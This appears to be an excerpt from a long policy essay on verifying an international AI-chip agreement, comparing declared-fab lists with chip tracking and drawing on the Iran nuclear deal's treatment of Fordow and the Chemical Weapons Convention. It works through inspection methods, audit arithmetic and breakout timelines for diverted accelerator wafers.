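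A list based on EUV would therefore miss China's main source of domestic accelerators. Adding older production lines would close that gap but lengthen the list. Scher and colleagues define an advanced chip as one made on a 28-nanometre process or better, which would add many fabs that have never made an accelerator. Each of those fabs would need inspectors, and needing fewer inspectors is one of the main reasons for having a short list.

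Inspectors can test for uranium because it is a chemical element, but someone has to define which chips count as AI accelerators. Scher and colleagues include neural processing units (NPUs) in their definition of AI chips, and most new phone processors contain one. They acknowledge that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips. In their draft, they largely avoid the problem by measuring the combined computing power of a cluster of chips, but a rule applied at the fab requires classifying each die while it is still on the wafer.

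A performance threshold would settle most cases. The draft's score is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores 15,824. Apple rates the AI unit in its A18 phone processor at 35 trillion operations a second, which gives a score of 280 if they are eight-bit operations. It would take more than 50 of those phones to match one H100, so phone processors would fall far below any sensible threshold.

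Gaming chips are harder to classify. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, a third of the H100's score. In his talk, Scher said the treaty was not really about gaming chips, because few individuals could afford enough of them to exceed its limit on unmonitored clusters. A fab rule could not rely on individuals' limited budgets. It would have to either count gaming chips as accelerators, which only List A fabs could make, or let barred lines make chips that a government might later assemble into a large cluster.

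Scher and colleagues also suggest recognising AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The memory test would miss some designs, such as accelerators from the American companies Groq and Cerebras that keep their working data on the processor itself and use no high-bandwidth memory. GlobalFoundries made Groq's first chip on a 14-nanometre process, well behind the leading edge.

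Fabs barred from making AI chips would find a permitted use more easily than Fordow did, because phone and computer chips already have buyers. But nobody would want to cap phone chip production as the deal capped Fordow's isotope work, so inspectors would have to look for a few forbidden wafers among many thousands of lawful ones.

A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so even weekly visits would give inspectors a dozen chances to find a forbidden batch. Daily access would matter more at declared fabs, where inspectors would have to count everything. Frequent visits would also expose trade secrets, and the owners of production lines barred from making accelerators would bear that risk without earning anything from the chips. The draft treaty allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive data centres, but it leaves the methods for inspecting fabs to an unwritten annex.

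Barring a line from making AI chips would not free up its inspectors, because someone would still have to check that it was obeying the ban. The argument from scarce inspectors holds only if barred lines need much lighter inspections than declared fabs, and the Iran deal did not rest on that assumption.

### Which fabs would go on each list

Companies seldom say which building made which chip. The table below matches products to sites, using company announcements and the processes each site is known to run. It relies on Chiam and colleagues for TSMC's 3-nanometre customers. Some contracts may have changed since the companies announced them.

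| Company and site | Process | AI accelerators | Illustrative list |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Tainan | 5- and 3-nanometre families | Nvidia Blackwell and Rubin, Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium3 | A |
| TSMC, Phoenix, Arizona | 4-nanometre | Nvidia Blackwell | A |
| TSMC, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | 2-nanometre | AMD MI455X | A |
| SMIC, Shanghai | 7-nanometre, without EUV | Huawei Ascend | A |
| Samsung, 4-nanometre lines | 4-nanometre | Groq chips, under a 2023 agreement | A or B |
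| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2-nanometre | Tesla AI6, under a 2025 contract | A or B |
| Samsung, Hwaseong | 2-nanometre | None announced; makes phone processors | B |
| Intel, Chandler, Arizona | 18A, comparable to 2-nanometre | None announced; makes laptop and server processors | B |
| Rapidus, Chitose, Japan | 2-nanometre, pilot line | None in volume | B |

The evidence is strongest for Arizona, where Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer in October 2025. The Tainan entry is inferred from the location of TSMC's main 5- and 3-nanometre lines. Intel is on List B even though it sells accelerators, because TSMC made its Gaudi 3.

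SMIC's fab is the least advanced on List A, but China would be unlikely to sign an agreement that closed its main domestic source of accelerators while leaving TSMC's Arizona fab open. The list would probably need at least one Chinese site for political reasons.

The barred lines would be Intel's, Rapidus's and at least one of Samsung's, which together are a small share of the world's leading-edge capacity. Most advanced phone chips come from TSMC lines that also make accelerators, so they would still be made at declared fabs. The rule would therefore move little production in its first years. Its main effect would be to stop accelerator production from spreading to companies that are trying to win AI customers.

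A stricter version would list individual production lines and bar TSMC's phone-chip lines from making AI chips, even at listed sites. This would reduce the capacity available for a sudden increase in accelerator output. But permitted and barred lines would then sit side by side, sharing staff and often the same wafer transport system, so inspectors could no longer treat the site's gate as the boundary. Natanz and Fordow were at least 100 km apart, and uranium had to travel between them by road. For chips, listing whole sites is more practical.

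### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already confines some dangerous products to approved sites. Its Schedule 1 lists chemicals with few uses other than as weapons, such as sarin and mustard agents. A member country may make them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, and may hold no more than one tonne in total.

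Most of this production has to take place at a "single small-scale facility" in each country. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit the facility and can monitor it with instruments.

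The convention allows some exceptions. A second site may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and other approved sites may make up to 10 kg a year each for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research or medicine do not have to declare it. Each government approves its own facilities. If a chip agreement also let governments approve their own fabs, the list would soon grow long, since any government with a promising fab could add it.

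Scher and colleagues cite the convention but do not use this part of it as a model for fabs. They quote the clause that subjects Schedule 1 chemicals to these limits, but as a precedent for controlling transfers, and they place it in Article VII when it is in Article VI. The 97 declared production facilities they mention were former weapons plants that their owners had to destroy or convert, not the small sites where production may continue.

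The convention's rules for ordinary chemical plants may be more useful for barred lines than anything in the Iran deal. Many of these plants could make weapons agents but don't. Governments declare the larger ones, and inspectors choose some of them at random, give five days' notice and stay for up to 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year across the two least sensitive categories combined. A chip agreement modeled on these rules would keep inspectors permanently at the declared fabs and use spot checks for barred lines. The notice would have to be much shorter than five days, which is too little time to finish a hidden batch of accelerators but enough to carry the unfinished wafers out of the building.

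Scale is the main difference between Schedule 1 chemicals and AI chips. Legitimate demand for Schedule 1 chemicals is so small that restricting where they can be made costs industry almost nothing, and the permitted facilities are too small to supply an army quickly. The declared fabs would be among the largest in the world and make millions of accelerators a year, so a government that decided to break the agreement would already have a full production line.

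The convention also shows how slowly a list of forbidden products can change. Its members added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, more than a year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. Using them as weapons was already illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for that purpose. But its limits on where a country could make a chemical applied only to those on the list. Chip designers work much faster, so a fab agreement would need a quick way to update its definition whenever someone built a useful accelerator that scored just below the threshold.

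## The case for tracking chips wherever they are made

Accelerators become dangerous when someone installs thousands of them where inspectors cannot see what they are running. Supporters of chip tracking conclude that rules should apply to the chips themselves, and that any fab could make accelerators as long as each one was recorded. Accelerators from a declared fab could still help train a forbidden model in a hidden data centre, and a monitored data centre is no riskier for using accelerators from an unlisted fab.

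On this view, a list of permitted fabs adds cost and little safety. Intel, Rapidus and Samsung would be unable to win accelerator orders for production lines left off the list, and their governments would have less reason to join. Scher and colleagues list being able to make and own AI chips without provoking other countries as an incentive to join their draft treaty. Regulators' mistakes would also do less harm under tracking. If they wrongly classed a gaming chip as an accelerator, its manufacturer would have to keep more records, whereas a site rule could force production to move to another fab.

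*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives reasons for governments to start by tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. Covert data centres may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training could let many small ones work as one. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 *Summary* of the paper adds that many data centres do not train AI.

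### Shavit's chip directory

Much of the current thinking goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a paper on how governments could check each other's large AI training runs. The paper also draws on the nuclear field, but its model is the IAEA's inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than a limit on where a country may enrich uranium.

Under Shavit's plan, inspectors would count chips at the fabs. In 2023, fewer than two dozen fabs in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. Companies would then have to transport the wafers, and later the dies, securely and verifiably. If any went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. This chain of custody would continue until the chip reached its final owner, whose name would go into a shared directory next to the chip's unique ID. The directory would need updating whenever an owner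 resold or damaged a chip.

Making the last holder responsible gives companies a reason to check on each other. A packaging plant would count the wafers in a box of 25 before signing for it, because it would then be responsible for any that were missing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same case, and adds that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, since a frontier training run needs so many chips.

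### From wafer to data centre

Chipmakers already keep many of the records that tracking would need, because they use them to trace defects. Each die has a known position on a numbered wafer. During the first tests, the tester can burn a serial number into tiny fuses on the die that links the die to a wafer, a date and a fab. The same tests show which dies are defective. Inspectors would want to watch those dies being destroyed, since a company could otherwise report good dies as scrap and keep them.

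The packaging plant then records which dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks went into each package, and gives the package its own serial number. Other companies mount the packages on boards and build the boards into servers. When the servers arrive at a data centre, inspectors can match the serial numbers against the shipping records.

An inventory audit tests whether such records are true. Inspectors count what a plant has in stock and compare it with what the records imply:

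expected stock = stock at last audit + items received − items shipped − items destroyed

Suppose a packaging plant had 50,000 dies at the last audit and has since received 400,000. It has shipped packages containing 380,000 and destroyed 10,000 in front of inspectors, so it should have 60,000 left. If inspectors count only 58,000, the plant has to explain what happened to 2,000 dies, enough for 1,000 two-die accelerators. Nuclear inspectors draw up similar balances for uranium, but they have to weigh and sample gas and powder, and every measurement has some error. Dies are easier to account for because inspectors can count them.

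Counting gets harder once the chips are in use. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the University of Oxford, judge that inspectors could not keep rechecking millions of chips at short intervals. They could check a random sample instead:

chance of catching a diversion ≈ 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^(number of chips checked)

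If a country had a million recorded chips and had secretly moved 1,000 of them, inspectors who asked to see 3,000 at random would have a 95% chance of asking for at least one of the missing chips. For the same chance, they would need to ask for nearly 30,000 if it had moved only 100, and more than 170,000 if it had moved 16, the number of H100s that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a project that needs thousands of chips, but not a small one.

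Sampling also requires identifiers that are very hard to copy, or a country could show inspectors the same chip twice. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a secret digital key that could serve as an identifier, but Harack and colleagues note serious doubts about how secure such keys are. If inspectors visit in person, they may be able to use a much cheaper method: sticking glitter to a chip, photographing the random pattern, and checking on the next visit that the pattern still matches the photograph.

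Recording each chip's exact location would worry armed forces, which do not want rivals to know where their computers are. Harack and colleagues suggest that a government could take public responsibility for a chip without saying exactly where it is. It would then have to back up its claims about the chip in other ways, such as accepting short-notice inspections.

### What the records would miss

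*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. The paper includes chain of custody as a way to rule out hidden data centres. Inspectors would confirm the location and owner of randomly chosen chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction, using cameras and unique IDs. Searching for suspicious buildings gets harder if a country spreads its AI work over many small sites, but Baker and colleagues think chain of custody could still work.

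Koopmanschap and Barten see existing chips as a challenge, though inspectors might retroactively confirm the locations and owners of many of them. They cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. A declared-fab rule would not help with those chips either, but the problem should shrink as they age.

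Tracking would also miss any chip that was never recorded, because inspectors cannot ask to see a chip they do not know exists, so the first count, at the fab, matters most. Harack and colleagues suggest tracking EUV machines to identify the relevant fabs, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret fabs cannot yet make frontier AI chips. But a declared fab could make undeclared accelerators on a phone-chip line, so inspectors would need access to every capable line. Tracking therefore needs about as many inspectors at fabs as a declared-fab rule does.

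Harack and colleagues also doubt that governments would let rivals verify how advanced chips are made. Companies such as TSMC and Nvidia owe their lead partly to trade secrets, and their home governments would see a leak as an economic and even a military risk. That part of their report is mainly about proving that a chip has no hidden features, which nobody can do after manufacture without destroying the chip. Counting wafers as they leave the fab would reveal much less about how chips are made. Still, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that chain-of-custody systems could become merely symbolic without routine and credible checks.

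### Memory and packaging as checkpoints

Inspectors could do their main check after the fab, at the plants that make HBM or join it to the processor. According to Epoch AI's figures for 2025, the big AI chip designers take a small share of advanced dies but most of the HBM and advanced packaging. Inspectors at a fab would therefore have to pick out accelerators from a much larger number of other chips, while most of what they saw at a memory or packaging plant would be for AI. Few companies do either kind of work. A finished package is also easier to recognise than a bare die because the memory sits next to the processor.

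The numbers at different companies should also match. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator uses two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. If a plant reported making 100,000 Rubins, it should have used 200,000 good dies and 800,000 good stacks. If the memory makers' records showed they had sent it 840,000 stacks, the other 40,000 should be in stock or listed as destroyed. If they were not, someone might have enough memory for another 5,000 accelerators. To hide that, a cheat would have to falsify records at both the packaging plant and a memory maker, which may be in different countries.

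Some accelerators use no high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging is starting to spread beyond TSMC. Shavit pointed out that the plants that handle wafers after fabrication are less concentrated than fabs, which is why the plan relies so heavily on secure transport. Baker and colleagues argue that a rational cheater will target the check least likely to catch it, so a set of checks is only about as strong as the weakest one. If packaging were the only checkpoint, a government planning to cheat would look for designs that did not need it, and could stockpile unpackaged dies in the meantime. Memory and packaging records are therefore more useful for testing the fab's count than for replacing it.

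### What eight proposals include

One table in Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 survey of proposed agreements covers ways to keep new chips from escaping control:

| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Reporting of computing use | 5 |
| Inspections of fabs | 3 |
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 |
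| Caps on chip production | 2 |
| Export controls on fab equipment | 2 |
| Detection of illegal chip trade | 2 |
| Financial intelligence | 2 |
| Export controls on other chips | 1 |
| Limits on cloud access for countries outside the agreement | 1 |

The survey has no row for confining production to named fabs, which suggests that the idea has played little part in the debate. However, the survey covers only detailed proposals and groups similar measures together, so it could have left out a brief suggestion.

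The counts are also conservative. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is the only proposal not marked as including a location registry, yet it calls for a central registry of who owns each chip and where they use it. The draft treaty is not marked as including fab inspections, although Article VI would monitor fabs by methods to be settled later.

The two proposals listed as including production caps are not listed as including fab inspections. Both would track production, but a cap is hard to enforce unless someone independent of the fab counts the chips.

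### When a country leaves the agreement

Tracking shows other governments what chips a country has only while that country cooperates, a weakness that supporters of declared fabs could point to. Harack and colleagues note that a country leaving an agreement might be able to seize any hardware on its territory. Its rivals would then know which chips it had seized but would no longer control them.

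Limits on capacity last longer, because a country that breaks an agreement still has to build whatever the agreement stopped it from building. The cap on centrifuges at Natanz would still have slowed a breakout even if Iran had expelled the inspectors. Scher and colleagues use similar reasoning when they propose stricter controls on chipmaking equipment than on chips.

The delay would vary greatly between countries. A country whose only production lines are barred from making AI accelerators would need several months to finish its first ones, while a country with a declared fab would already be making them.

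Any realistic list of declared fabs would include some in the United States and China, the two countries most likely to worry about each other. A rule that limited only where chips are made would delay a breakout by Japan much more than one by either of them. The agreement could delay an American or Chinese breakout only by limiting how many lines the declared fabs could run or how many accelerators they could make. The possibility that a country will withdraw is therefore a better argument for capping capacity than for restricting locations.

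Supporters of tracking could answer that chips themselves might enforce the rules. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a digitally signed licence. If a country expelled inspectors, the licences would stop and its chips would soon lose most of their value. Governments may be reluctant to give rivals that power over their computers, though the agreement could require several parties to approve any shutdown.

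The larger difficulty is security. Baker and colleagues report several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets broke leading companies' hardware protections. Replacing four million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion. Scher and colleagues think secure ways to govern chips remotely are probably two to five years away, but are optimistic that retrofitting existing chips could take only one to two years if governments were already tracking them. Even then, a country with its own fab could leave the agreement and start making chips without the lock.

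### Using both

Tracking would make it easier to enforce a rule limiting production to declared fabs. A chip's serial number would identify the wafer and fab it came from, which taking the chip apart may not reveal. The rule would also make tracking easier, because accelerators would enter the tracking system at fewer places.

The draft treaty would halt AI chip production wherever tracking was not in place, which already comes close to limiting production to a list of approved fabs. Any fab could join that list by accepting tracking, while a closed list would also require other governments to agree to each addition.

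A compromise would be to keep the list open but cap the total capacity of the fabs on it. Baker and colleagues see rules on making AI hardware as a costly way for governments to slow the growth of computing power if they need more time to prepare defences. Under a cap, Rapidus could start making accelerators in Japan once inspectors were tracking its output, but another fab would have to give up some of its share.

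## Could inspectors tell that a barred line was making AI chips?

At Fordow, inspectors had to look for one substance, uranium, and any they found beyond the old residue already on record was evidence of a breach. Uranium is also very hard to clean up. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in particles too small to see. In early 2023 the IAEA reported that samples from Fordow contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%.

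Inspectors would have to examine the circuit pattern to tell that a barred line had switched from phone processors to accelerators, because a swab would reveal nothing useful.

Scher and colleagues discuss a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback, but note that even then governments would have to check that the remaining fabs were making only other kinds of chip.

### How easy AI chips are to recognise

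Scher and colleagues would recognise AI chips by their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and matrix circuits, and they write that "the chips themselves are easily differentiated". But in the article's notes they say it is difficult to tell what a chip does from its outward characteristics. The first claim is reasonable for a finished accelerator in a laboratory, though it is less helpful at a fab.

The packaging plant adds the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a wafer leaving a barred line has none. Inspectors could instead look for the circuits that connect a processor to HBM, which usually run along the edges of the die. Phone and gaming chips have different circuits there because they use other kinds of memory. This check would identify Nvidia's H100 before packaging but would miss accelerators that don't use HBM.

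Nvidia's L40S is a data-centre accelerator that uses the same general type of memory as a gaming card. Nvidia builds it around the same die as the GeForce RTX 4090. Nobody looking at a wafer of those dies could tell which would go to gamers and which to data centres.

AMD's MI300X uses HBM, but AMD divides the processor into eight small compute dies, stacked on larger dies that hold the memory connections. A barred line could make only the compute dies, which have no HBM circuits for inspectors to find.

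Matrix circuits are an even weaker sign, since phone processors and gaming chips have them too. Inspectors would have to judge how much matrix arithmetic a die could do.

### Where a legal definition could draw the line

The draft treaty defines AI chips mainly by purpose, as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations". The term may also cover other hardware that someone could effectively repurpose, and a note in brackets calls for a more precise definition in an annex. Inspectors could measure or estimate a die's area, transistor count or performance, but they cannot measure its purpose.

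Die area also determines how many dies fit on a wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

The table applies the formula to five dies. Apple, AMD and Nvidia have published most of the other figures, though the phone processor's area comes from teardowns. The performance score is the one in the draft treaty.

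| Die | Used in | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Transistors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro | Phones | 104 | 614 | 19 billion | 280 |
| AMD MI300X compute die | Accelerators | 115 | 552 | 153 billion in the whole package | 20,900 for the whole package |
| Nvidia AD102 | Gaming cards and the L40S | 609 | 89 | 76 billion | 5,300 in the RTX 4090 |
| Nvidia GB202 | Gaming and workstation cards | 750 | 69 | 92 billion | 6,700 in the RTX 5090 |
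| Nvidia H100 | Accelerators | 814 | 63 | 80 billion | 15,824 |

A limit on die area would easily separate the H100 from the phone processor, but it would not work for AMD's compute die, which is only about a tenth larger than the phone processor. A limit on transistors would cover the AMD accelerator if inspectors added up all the dies in the package, but a limit low enough to cover the H100 would also cover the RTX 5090's gaming die, which has more transistors.

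Performance is the closest measure of what the agreement would be meant to limit, and it ranks chips sensibly. But inspectors cannot determine it by examining a wafer, because it depends on how fast the finished chip runs and which circuits the manufacturer leaves switched on. A manufacturer could sell a chip with half its matrix units disabled by software and enable them later.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adopts the criteria in US export controls, which are total performance, performance per unit of die area, and whether a company markets the chip for data centres. The marketing test makes sense for commercial exports but would not help inspectors identify accelerators that a government makes in secret, because the government would not market them.

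Any threshold would also become outdated. MIRI considers most ordinary processors and most graphics chips sold outside data centres too weak to need monitoring for now, but expects governments to revise what counts as AI hardware as algorithms improve. A chip that a barred line had been making lawfully might then become forbidden, even though the line was still making it in the same way.

### How the United States handled the same problem

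The US government has already written a definition of AI chips that a fab could apply. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* to stop Chinese companies from ordering accelerators through intermediaries that lied about what the chips could do.

BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A customer could order a die just below the threshold and have another company combine it with others in a more powerful package. Foundries could not always determine a chip's performance from its design file. Their contracts might forbid them from reading the file, and BIS acknowledged that judging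 performance this way can be difficult.

The 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or better, BIS presumes that it is a restricted data-centre chip. Companies could overcome the presumption in either of two main ways:

- **A trusted designer.** BIS had approved the company that designed the chip, or the company was based in Taiwan or certain other countries and agreed to extra reporting.
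- **A small enough package.** The foundry, or a packaging company that BIS had approved, attested that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

BIS calculates the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. The test therefore limits total die area, and the limit tightens as processes improve. At 150 million transistors per square millimetre, the 30-billion-transistor threshold corresponds to 200 mm². At 300 million, roughly the published estimates for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, it corresponds to 100 mm², about the size of a phone processor.

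Most phone chips pass anyway, because the original list of 33 approved designers includes Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek. It also includes Nvidia and AMD. The rule was meant to keep accelerators away from particular buyers, and trusting established designers serves that purpose. An agreement between rival governments could not rely on such trust, because the government responsible for enforcing the ban might be the one ordering the chips.

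The rule is still in force and is now stricter. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a further rule took effect on 19 November. It narrowed how foundries and packaging companies can overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

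An arms control agreement could use the same presumption without relying on trusted designers. A barred line could print only designs that inspectors had registered, and printing any other pattern would be a breach, whatever the chip was for. Inspectors would then classify each design once instead of classifying every wafer. Governments would still have to make a political decision about gaming chips, but they could make it before production started.

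### What inspectors could check in the fab

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) listed fab inspections among ten ways to check compliance. They suggested that inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. On a barred line, such an estimate would show how large a breakout could be, but not whether one had begun.

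Wasil and colleagues also proposed examining a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production, to confirm that they contained any monitoring hardware an agreement required. Any chip without that hardware would be a violation. Forbidden chips are harder to find by sampling, because if only a few wafers in a thousand are forbidden, most samples will miss them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as highly feasible, with a timeline of less than a year. That rating assumes strong political support for an agreement. The paper also assumes a government might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks, but it does not examine how inspectors would find accelerators on a line full of other chips.

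Inspectors could first check the design file, which contains everything they might want to know but is also what chip companies most want to protect. They could examine each design once, under supervision, and record a digital fingerprint of the file. They could later use the fingerprint to check that the fab was using the same file, without reading it again.

Masks are probably the best thing for inspectors to check, because a line cannot print an accelerator without them. A lithography machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time. The H100 nearly fills that area, so each of its masks holds one die. A mask for a phone processor has room for about eight. Inspectors could tell the two apart by counting the dies on a mask, without examining the circuits.

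When designs are closer in size, inspectors could check that each mask matches a registered design, using machines that mask shops already have for comparing masks with design files. They could then seal the mask's case and record its identification code. A camera at the loading port of each lithography machine would show whether anyone used an unregistered mask. The cameras would have to cover every machine at all hours, because a mask is about 15 cm square and easy to carry in.

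In an inventory audit, inspectors should count wafers rather than working chips, because this would make diversion harder to hide. The share of good dies varies and companies keep it secret, so a fab might explain a shortage of chips as a bad month. It would still have to account for every wafer, including those full of defective dies.

Inspectors could also look at finished wafers. An H100 wafer has about 60 large dies and a phone processor wafer has about 600 small ones, a difference visible to the naked eye. This check works less well on a line that makes gaming chips, and hardly at all against small compute dies like AMD's. A fab could print a few of these small dies among lawful phone processors, so inspectors would need to look at every die in the pattern.

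Inspectors could also take a few dies at random and have a laboratory compare their circuits with the registered design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests this kind of check to confirm that chips contain required safety features. The comparison would destroy the dies, but each wafer contains many.

Inspectors could test a chip's performance only after it was packaged. The United States already has a similar test for some exports, since BIS (2026) made independent performance testing in the United States a condition of licensing certain chips for China. Such a test could settle a dispute about a declared product, but it would not find wafers that a fab had hidden.

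Shipping records are the last check at the fab. Phone processors and accelerators usually go to different packaging lines, so a shipment of supposed phone wafers to a plant that attaches HBM would need an explanation. Inspectors could also check the packaging plants themselves, but this is useful only if they know about all of them.

### Protecting trade secrets

Many of these checks could expose trade secrets, so fab owners would object to them. Arms controllers deal with similar objections through managed access, in which the host hides whatever is irrelevant to the inspectors' question. Wasil and colleagues recommend the same principle for AI inspections.

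Chips suit managed access quite well, because the most useful evidence is much larger in scale than the most valuable secrets. The edges of a die are millimetres apart, while the features that make a process competitive measure tens of nanometres or less. A deliberately blurred photograph of a wafer would show the number and size of the dies without revealing anything about the transistors. Inspectors would not need to see the settings of the etching machines.

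Inspectors would need a sharper image to tell a gaming chip from an accelerator, because they would have to see how the designer had divided up the die. That layout is sensitive before a product launch but much less so afterwards, when companies such as TechInsights can buy the chip, photograph it and sell the images. For unreleased designs, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a small group of experts from each country, working under strict information security.

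Under managed access, a fab could alter photographs taken by its own machines or leave boxes off the list it gives inspectors. Inspectors would therefore need their own cameras and their own count of what entered the building. Wafers travel in sealed boxes because dust ruins them, so the fab would also have to build a clean viewing station where inspectors could open any box they chose.

### Diverting 1,000 wafers a month

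Suppose a barred line starts 20,000 wafers a month and secretly prints H100-class dies on 1,000 of them. Nvidia gives the H100's area as 814 mm², so about 63 dies fit on each wafer. Assuming 60% of the dies work, each wafer yields about 38 processors, and the line makes about 38,000 a month.

Inspectors at a fab could tolerate missing half a wafer, because less than that would supply the 16 H100s that the draft treaty allows outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the amount of training that the draft prohibits. The 16-chip limit applies to each cluster, not to a whole country, and the draft forbids owners from linking smaller groups of chips to get around it.

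They could not tolerate missing much more. At the same efficiency, 38,000 processors diverted over a month could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. A box of 25 wafers would yield about 950 processors, which could perform as many operations in about 12 days.

Random checks would find the larger diversion quickly. Wafers spend about three months on the line, so the line would hold about 2,400 boxes at any time. After three months of cheating, 120 of them, or 5%, would contain forbidden wafers. Inspectors who opened 59 boxes chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one box with forbidden wafers.

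A single forbidden box would be much harder to find. Inspectors who opened 59 boxes in one day would have only a 2.5% chance of finding it. But the box would stay on the line for about 90 days, and if they opened 59 boxes every day, their chance of finding it before it left would be nearly 90%. This assumes that they could choose from every box in the building and would recognise the pattern when they saw it. They very likely would recognise it on a line making only phone processors. If the line made large gaming chips, they would have to compare each wafer with a registered design, which would be a lot of work at 59 boxes a day.

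To train a model, the diverted dies would also need HBM, advanced packaging, testing, circuit boards, servers and networking equipment. At five stacks of HBM each, 38,000 H100s would need 190,000 stacks. The processors alone would draw about 27 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with around 10,000 H100s, so the agencies would have a good chance of noticing one with 38,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, which is roughly what one box of wafers would supply. That smaller project would need fewer than 5,000 stacks of memory, which a government could have stockpiled beforehand.

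These later steps take another 10 to 16 weeks. So if inspectors found the forbidden wafers within a month of their first exposure, other governments would have about four to six months to respond before the first accelerators were ready.

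## Should a barred site be converted or closed?

A government that wanted accelerators from a barred line could leave the agreement and make them openly, much as Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in 2019 while inspectors watched. Other governments would then have to respond before the line was converted back. Closing the line beforehand, rather than converting it, would give them more time, if they could persuade its owner to agree.

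### The argument over Fordow

In 2012 the six powers asked Iran to shut Fordow. At talks in Almaty, Kazakhstan, in February 2013, they softened this demand, asking Iran to suspend enrichment there and accept conditions that would make a quick restart difficult. Earlier that month, Alaeddin Boroujerdi, who chaired the Iranian parliament's national security committee, had said that Fordow would never close, because Iran had a duty to protect its nuclear sites from attack.

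Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, kept demanding closure, and in September 2013 made it one of four conditions for any deal. President Obama came close to the same view that December, when he said Iran did not need "an underground, fortified facility like Fordow" for a peaceful programme. Building a reactor-fuel plant inside a mountain is useful only if its owner expects someone to bomb it, as Iran did. Iran's critics thought it had chosen the mountain so that it could make a nuclear weapon there undisturbed.

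Iran's leaders treated dismantling as a question of national pride as well as security. President Hassan Rouhani told CNN in January 2014 that Iran would not destroy any of its existing centrifuges "under any circumstances."

Conversion gave each side something it could defend at home. When the negotiators announced the outline of the deal in April 2015, Obama said that Iran would no longer enrich uranium at Fordow. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said the same day that none of the measures would "include closing any of our facilities". Both statements were accurate because Fordow would stay open but stop enriching uranium. Netanyahu was also right when he complained to the US Congress a month earlier that under the planned deal "not a single nuclear facility would be demolished".

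The best argument for converting Fordow was that Iran would not have signed a deal that closed it. Inspectors with daily access to a working site would also know what was in the tunnels. Governments would have had to watch a closed site too, in case Iran reopened it. But the tunnels, the power supply and 1,044 centrifuges would still be there when the restrictions ended or Iran stopped observing them.

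### Fordow from 2016 to 2026

Iran kept uranium out of Fordow for almost four years after Implementation Day in January 2016. TVEL, the fuel subsidiary of Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom, began converting the two isotope cascades in 2017. They were to produce xenon and tellurium for medical use, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia suspends Fordow project in Iran*.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, but his government issued waivers that let foreign companies keep working at Fordow. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then began dropping them in May 2019, one step about every 60 days.

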